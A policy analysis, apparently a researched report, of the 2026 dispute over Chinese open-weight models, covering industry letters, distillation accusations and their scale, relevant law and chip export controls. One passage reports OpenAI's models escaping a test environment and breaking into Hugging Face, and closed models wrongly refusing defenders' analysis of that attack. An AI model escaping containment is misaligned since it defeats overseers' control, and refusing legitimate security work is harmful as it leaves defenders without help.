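The Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, sent the first letter on 22 July to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and others. Nearly 200 companies backed it, including the privacy software maker Proton and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The letter, which was about Chinese models, asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions, and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

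Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, said a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and be "great for Anthropic", as quoted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. He probably overstates the harm to large users such as DoorDash, which could replace most of its Chinese models quickly. But a ban could ruin a small company that, like Lindy, depends on the low price of Chinese models.

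Nvidia and Microsoft led the second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organizations published on 24 July. It never mentions China. The signatories make the arguments about access, competition and customers' control that Amodei largely accepted. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and they oppose "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as normal, while accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" warrant targeted legal remedies.

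Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that the second letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Those reports almost certainly prompted it. Still, a company could sign the letter and also want the government to punish Moonshot. Just Security overlooks this when it describes the letter as a plea not to restrict Chinese models. It also quotes the letter as asking for "continued access", a phrase from the Little Tech letter. These errors make OpenAI and Google, which later signed the second letter, look more committed to Chinese models than they were.

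### Does a company's business predict its position?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. The first 25 signatories fit this well, as Tom's Hardware found that none sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chip and server sellers, cloud operators, business software firms and investors. Those that develop models, such as Meta and Mistral, publish their weights, though one, Reflection, had yet to release a model.

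Nvidia benefits because every additional model needs chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, so companies that run open models may become more important buyers. Firms that build products on other companies' models benefit from lower prices. The president of one such firm, Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. DoorDash signed later.

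| Company | How it earns money from AI | Signed the Nvidia and Microsoft letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | chips | 24 July |
| Microsoft | cloud hosting, software | 24 July |
| OpenAI | access to closed models | 25 July |
| Google | access to closed models, cloud hosting | 25 July |
| Amazon | cloud hosting | by 2 August |
| SpaceX | access to closed models | by 3 August |
| Anthropic | access to closed models | no |

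The signing date for OpenAI and Google comes from Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI seems to have signed slightly earlier, since TechRadar saw a list that included it but not Google. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) names Amazon among 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 a day later.

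Selling closed models predicted which companies had not signed on the first day, but not which would refuse to sign. Of the four closed-model sellers in the table, only Anthropic did not sign. Google's signature is easy to explain, because it also runs a cloud business and regularly releases open models. OpenAI's is harder to explain, because its business is much like Anthropic's, and in March 2025 it had raised a possible ban on Chinese models in allied countries' data centers.

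OpenAI's people were still warning about Chinese models that week. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 23 July that one OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Ball wrote that he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for users of Chinese models without banning them. Weber and Renbarger asked in passing whether he also wanted this, and Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", and the company signed two days later.

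Forlini thinks OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer, having just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models. A spokesperson had already told Axios, for *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models. OpenAI had moved away from the ban it raised in 2025, but it gave up little by signing, since the letter left room for action against unlawful copying and didn't require it to drop its complaints about distillation.

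Restrictions may not help the leading companies. Axios notes that restrictions could raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption, which might hurt the leaders' margins. A company that sells only closed models has an interest in weaker open rivals, but it also needs customers to keep finding new uses for AI.

### An anonymous claim and Anthropic's denial

The critics' most damaging allegation is that leading AI laboratories or their allies have privately proposed banning open-source models. A source close to the administration told Axios that they had brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Amodei wrote a week later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

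Both statements can be true. The source did not name a company, and "allies" could mean investors or think tanks. OpenAI had proposed a limited ban in writing. The two sides may also mean different things by "ban". An official who opposed a proposal to put Moonshot on the Entity List might have seen it as a ban, while the company behind it might have seen it as a penalty for distillation.

The allegation rests on one unnamed person, who gave no dates or documents and who, in the same article, criticized the measures under discussion for their chilling effect. Officials were fighting over the issue at the time, and a story about self-serving laboratories helped one side. Amodei spoke on the record, and the public documents from 2025 support him, but he too has an interest, and he spoke only for Anthropic. The claim is a good reason to ask which companies met which officials, but it is not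 evidence against Anthropic in particular.

### Old requests with new reasons

Companies have used Chinese competition to argue for policies they already wanted. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI cited DeepSeek to argue that training on copyrighted material should be legal. Meta cited it to argue against export controls on open models, which Meta said would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Both had lobbied for these policies before DeepSeek became well known. Anthropic cited DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for government testing.

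The critics do this as well. Axios observed that Sacks's prescription after K3 was the same one he had championed for years.

Platformer's point that the companies wanted these policies before DeepSeek appeared weakens both the claim that DeepSeek made the policies necessary and the claim that the companies turned to Washington because a cheap rival had frightened them. Distillation fits the critics' account better, because neither company mentioned it in its March 2025 requests. But evidence of copying has grown since then, so a company that cared only about theft might also have raised it only later.

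### Why an interested motive does not settle the matter

Forlini wrote that everyone speaking out against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate. If self-interest were enough to discredit a policy, it would discredit almost every position in this dispute.

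A company can also profit from a policy that is good for everyone else. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI asked for court remedies against Google. It said Google had paid tens of billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers and was now doing the same with AI. OpenAI would gain from such remedies, but consumers might too. Whether consumers would gain depends on how the market works, and outsiders can study that without knowing why OpenAI asked.

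Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how much a rival copied from it. The effects of a policy are easier to check. For example, supporters of open models say that cyber defenders need these models, and an incident in July provides some evidence. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Closed American models refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face had signed the second letter, but that does not change what happened. The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams fuller access.

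Some objections also come from people with no obvious commercial stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would stop American security researchers from examining the models while everyone else still could. An exemption for research would address both objections, but it would not help the start-ups.

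A statement can be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. A ban on Chinese models would help Anthropic's sales, so Amodei's opposition to one deserves somewhat more weight than his support for measures that hold back Anthropic's rivals. The difference is small because he was also under public pressure to disown the ban, and Anthropic could still gain from chip controls and action against distillation.

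## How much rival models owe to distillation

Supporters and critics of restrictions disagree sharply about copying. Action against distillation would take away an advantage that Moonshot did not earn if most of K3's ability comes from Anthropic's models, but if little of it does, the same action would mostly punish a competitor for selling a good model cheaply. AI companies and US officials have disclosed a fair amount about how much Chinese developers took from American models, but very little about how much this improved the Chinese models.

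### How distillation works

A developer starts with prompts in the area it wants to improve, say several thousand programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning behind them as it can get. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, on the rest. For each answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

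L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. L falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answer, so training the student to lower L gradually makes it write more like the teacher.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne carried its report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short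 of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

A developer that distills its own model can use a more powerful method. It can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, as well as the token it chose, and train the student to match those probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that this is efficient because the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success, gives one number for a whole attempt. In Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, a small model that learned from a teacher's grading of its own attempts scored 74% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, compared with 55% when it only imitated finished answers. Learning from the teacher's grading took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

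Outsiders cannot do the same with Claude or GPT, because their developers do not reveal these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo models, made this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He prefers to call the outsiders' method "training on synthetic data". Microsoft researchers have reported a way to get some of the benefit from text alone, but a Chinese developer copying an American model is mostly limited to the weaker method.

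In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The teacher model's answers provide a first set of examples, but the developer still has to generate and filter many more and put the student model through extensive reinforcement learning. The student must produce its own attempts at that stage, which takes most of the computing power. Distillation also does not replace pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens. Researchers have often found that a smaller model teaches better than the strongest one, and that some teachers make the student worse.

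### What the accusers disclosed

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation of distillation after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It said DeepSeek had evaded safeguards to extract reasoning that OpenAI's models hide from users, but it did not publish how many accounts or exchanges were involved. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, reported by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work.

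Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the three companies gained access through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data on some of Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

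The White House made the same charge in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract American models' capabilities, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba too and asked for the government's help. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that export controls did not cover this kind of copying.

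On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A token count cannot establish that claim, because it measures what the companies took and not how much it contributed to the quality of their models. It is also unclear how much of the evidence the agencies gathered themselves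 and how much came from the American AI companies.

That same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much higher numbers, based on campaigns the company had found since February.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
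| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Anthropic has not released the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the counts. It also has an interest in a large estimate. It argued in its February post that Chinese progress did not prove chip controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That argument is weaker if Chinese developers gained little from copying.

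The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed partly support the accusers. They show that researchers openly describe training on American models' answers, and that companies have built software to automate the work. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents also show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though without telling companies to distill American models. None of this confirms Anthropic's numbers or the use of false accounts.

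### What the counts amount to

In its February post, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges but didn't give a token count. If an average exchange held 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. That would be about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, the model underneath R1, and too little to build a competitive language model from alone.

But distilled answers go into a later stage of training, where much less data can make a large difference. In the clearest example, from its paper on R1, DeepSeek trained six small models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples from a version of R1. One of these models solved 73% of the problems on the AIME math contest, while the same starting model solved only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The 16 million exchanges with Claude were 20 times as many as DeepSeek's samples, but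 each probably helped less, because R1 was far ahead of those small models, while Claude's lead over the large models that Moonshot and MiniMax were building was narrower.

In the February figures, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to about 300 million tokens, at 2,000 tokens each. That was less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it had used on its small models. Lambert thought a small team had probably been experimenting without much of the company knowing, and that the effect on DeepSeek's next large model would be negligible. He thought Anthropic still listed DeepSeek first because it is the Chinese AI company Americans know best. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were about four times the 800,000 samples and MiniMax's 13 million about 16 times, so either company had enough to improve a model's coding or tool use.

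Lambert assumed much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have taken 150 to 400 billion tokens together, with MiniMax taking most of them. For comparison, he and his colleagues used about 20 billion tokens of such examples to train Olmo 3, and he thought ten times as many would have been reasonable. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what these companies could do.

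The September numbers make DeepSeek's share harder to dismiss. In two weeks of July, the company had 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, and more than 1.5 trillion on Lambert's lowest assumption. At that size, the data would no longer be small even compared with a pretraining corpus.

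Not all of those exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The practice is deceptive and exposed customers' private data, but forwarding a request to save computing power doesn't improve a company's own model unless the company keeps the answer. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems and study model designs. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. In these cases the companies used Claude partly as a research assistant, which may have helped them as much as the copied answers did.

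Anthropic's case is strongest against Alibaba. Anthropic attributed by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, described how Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training examples, and named Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the models trained on them. It did not link Moonshot's exchanges to K3 in this way.

### R1 and K3

The evidence of copying is among the weakest for the two models that most alarmed American companies. DeepSeek's paper describes an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers. R1 itself started from a few thousand worked examples and then went through more reinforcement learning. When *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added that the web pages used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.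 R1 therefore learned something from OpenAI's models, as almost any model trained on the recent web does, but OpenAI has not shown that DeepSeek took more than that.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that R1's efficiency gain came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning. He had warned earlier that year about the security risks of Chinese models, so he has no obvious reason to favor DeepSeek.

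US officials made accusations about K3 within a week of Moonshot's announcement. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy American models on a large scale while avoiding detection, and had used it on Anthropic's Fable. He released no evidence, as researchers soon pointed out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

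After a White House official accused Kimi of copying Anthropic, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a Guinness record by training a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The joke overstates his case. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) mentions that the US had temporarily put export controls on Fable, so 1 July was probably the date of its return rather than its debut. A developer can also add distilled examples near the end of training, long after the expensive work has begun.

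Even so, Lambert thinks K3's schedule left too little time for distilling Fable to have had any effect on it, though doing so might help later models. He doubts that a company could afford to use such an expensive model heavily during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September report does not support Kratsios's claim either. It covers activity up to August and describes Moonshot sending the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, an older and weaker family of models. The only company it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. Moonshot may well have learned from Claude while building K3, but there is little public evidence that it copied Fable.

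Bessent did not explain what he meant by watermarks. He may have meant Chinese models that call themselves Claude, which Lambert considers a sign of training on Claude's output. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes training an Olmo model on other models' answers to test how this habit spreads. When asked who it worked for, the model named OpenAI in seven of eight samples after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little such effect. A model that calls itself Claude has therefore probably seen Claude's answers, possibly on the open web, but this does not show how many it saw or how much they helped. A model that never calls itself Claude could still have been trained on many of Claude's answers.

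Moonshot AI instead attributes K3's quality to changes in the model's architecture and better training data, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. This claim also comes from an interested party, but Moonshot published the design, and Lambert traced part of it through several earlier papers, some of them academic. He concluded that copying contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

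### How much of the gap distillation closes

A US official who knew about talks with Chinese regulators in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Properly measuring how much a model owes to distillation would require training it twice, once with the distilled examples and once without. Only the Chinese developers could do this with their own models, and they have strong reasons not to publish the result. The controlled comparisons that exist, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, measure how much a company's small model gains from its own larger one. They show that distillation can work very well, but they are weak evidence about a very large model whose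 developer can see only a competitor's text. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has not published the size of the gain or which model it started with.

Lambert expects distillation to become less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He favors open models, but his argument is based on how developers everywhere now train and doesn't require trusting Chinese companies. But the number of exchanges rose steeply between Anthropic's two reports, and companies probably wouldn't go to so much trouble for data they didn't value. Part of the rise may reflect better detection.

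On this evidence, copying probably saves Chinese developers time and computing power in the later stages of training, especially in areas such as coding agents, where American models lead. It is unlikely to be the main reason their models are good. Fedasiuk similarly expects that stopping the attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. The American companies would gain some time, but their customers would still have a cheaper alternative.

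Lambert points out that a distilled model sometimes overtakes the model it learned from, so Amodei's claim that distillation can never bring China level with the American frontier also needs qualifying. A version of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes this partly to distillation from Opus inside the company. He thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American ones this way, but he does not rule it out.

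### Existing law

Leading companies forbid this kind of copying in their terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. Such terms have existed for years. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers used to worry about breaking them, but that the companies never took action against these groups. A company can close an account or sue over a breach, but a lawsuit is of little use if the account holder is fictitious.

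Copyright gives AI companies even less protection against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers probably have no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer.

Trade-secret law protects confidential information from being obtained by improper means, but it expressly permits reverse engineering. A company can hardly claim that the answers it sells to the public are secret. It has a better claim to its models' hidden reasoning, especially if a competitor used stolen credentials to get it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, expects that neither trade-secret law nor the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, would hold up against coordinated extraction by companies tied to a foreign state.

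The Just Security essay recommends turning to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that rely on stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place abroad. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission has power over physical goods, not data sent electronically. Americans download the weights of Chinese models or use the models over the internet, so unless Congress changes the law, the commission probably could not keep K3 out of the country even if Anthropic proved its case.

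### The Model Theft bill

A bill in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says it would order an assessment of foreign attacks on closed American models, create a public list of the attackers, and authorize the government to sanction them or put them on the Entity List. The bill was still before Congress in July.

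The Center for Data Innovation broadly supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. This objection bears on the charge of regulatory capture because each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time. If a breach is enough to make a foreign developer an attacker, OpenAI and Anthropic help decide which of their competitors the government may sanction. A French start-up that trained on a few thousand of Claude's answers, obtained under its own name, could fall under the same definition as Alibaba. Officials would still have to choose to act, but the threat of sanctions alone might discourage customers.

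A second bill, with sponsors from both parties and both chambers, would only make it easier for developers and security researchers to share information about attacks, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office. It would help the leading companies defend themselves without giving them a say over who may compete.

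### The double-standard objection

American developers trained their own models on books, journalism, code and websites, mostly without asking the people who made them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics question why a company may train on a novelist's work without permission if competitors may not train on the output of its models.

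China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called the practice widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second claim is true, but it does not answer the complaint about false accounts.

The companies have a stronger case against fraud than against distillation itself. They could argue that distillation produces a direct substitute for the original, but this does little to help them because many authors and publishers say the same about chatbots. The judge in the authors' case made a similar distinction in June 2025, before the settlement, when he ruled that training on the books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. By that standard, Anthropic can fairly complain of stolen credit cards and fake identities,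 but it has a weak basis for complaining that another model learned from what Claude wrote.

### Punishing the fraud

Fedasiuk makes the same distinction, proposing that the United States sanction Chinese laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale but not restrict distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He adds that a rule limiting American developers to models that nobody can distill would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" to everyone else's detriment. He believes Washington already has the legal tools it needs. One possible tool is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which IAPS had recommended considering in March alongside the Entity List.

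This proposal separates theft from competition better than the others, because officials would have to show false identities, stolen payment details or something similar. A developer that paid for its access openly would not be penalized. But the proposal could miss companies that obtain a model's outputs without opening false accounts themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Penalties also might not deter anyone. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and China has threatened countermeasures.

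The companies can also do more themselves to limit distillation. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training, and it checks some kinds of customers more strictly. Lambert notes that a company that considered distillation an extreme danger could offer its best model only inside its own products, making it harder for outsiders to collect answers in bulk. He doubts that any leading company will do this, because selling direct access to models is too important to the business. Government penalties, if they worked, would reduce copying while letting the companies keep that revenue.

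## What chip export controls do to developers of open models

Copying a stronger model through distillation saves a developer some computing power, but it still needs thousands of chips to train its own model, try out ideas and serve customers. American companies design the best of those chips, so the US government can probably slow a Chinese developer more by withholding chips than by punishing distillation. American companies split differently over chip controls than over open weights. Anthropic wants tighter controls, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD have lobbied against them, and OpenAI and Google belong to a trade group that opposes the main bills in Congress.

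### Which chips need a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It sorts chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Including the length puts chips that work with short numbers on the same scale as chips that work with long ones. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

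BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to license applications for the H100 and similar chips, meaning it will almost always refuse a license, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are off limits altogether. BIS decides case by case for a few other chips.

The original rule of October 2022 covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia made a chip with slower data exchange and sold it in China as the H800 until the US government extended the rule to cover it a year later.

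| Date | What the US government did | What it meant for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses for the most powerful AI chips | No H100, but they could buy the H800 |
| October 2023 | Extended the requirement to the H800 | They could still buy the H20, which is worse at training models but good at running them |
| January 2025 | Issued the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Little, because the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
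| April 2025 | Required licenses for the H20 | No H20 until July, when the government agreed to license it |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case | They could apply to buy, with a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and outside testing |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that do large amounts of work for Chinese companies | They may lose chips they rent abroad |

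The timing suggests that the controls were not only a response to open-weight rivals. The first round came more than two years before DeepSeek's R1, when no Chinese open model threatened American prices. In the year after R1, the government mostly loosened the controls. Anthropic asked for a control on the H20 chip in March 2025, and the government imposed one in April but reversed it in July.

The latest rule fits the critics' account better, because it came four months after Moonshot's K3. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had already talked of blacklisting Moonshot. But the administration was also facing questions about smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final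 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chips reaching China and the prospect of tough congressional oversight.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers have got around the controls by buying smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a long supply chain, in which other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers that then pass through several buyers.

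Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said computers often sat in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

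Renting chips abroad is simpler than importing them, because export controls were written for goods that cross borders, and a developer in Beijing that rents chips in Malaysia receives only data over the internet. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It is unclear whether all such arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past ones.

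### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data center customers from other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through an office in Singapore.

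"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, a little over a third of the number of H800s (2,048) that DeepSeek used to train V3. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips to run a modest service or adapt an existing model. BIS adds up the chips in data centers that share work over a network, so renting 700 H100s in each of ten connected data centers would exceed the threshold. If the data centers stay separate, the start-up can serve customers from them but can hardly train one very large model across them.

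The rule also covers changes of use. An owner who bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs a license at that point. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that don't get one risk losing access to American chips. Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect on Chinese models.

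BIS now also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies based in the United States can qualify for an exemption, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of powerful models.

An American cloud company can apparently keep running K3's published weights for its American customers, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. The rule therefore gives a Chinese developer that is short of chips one more reason to publish its weights and let foreign companies run the model. Chip controls could push developers toward the open releases that put pressure on the leading companies' prices.

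### Amodei's case after R1

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 within about a week of R1's release, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Many people had taken R1's low cost to mean that the controls had failed or no longer mattered.

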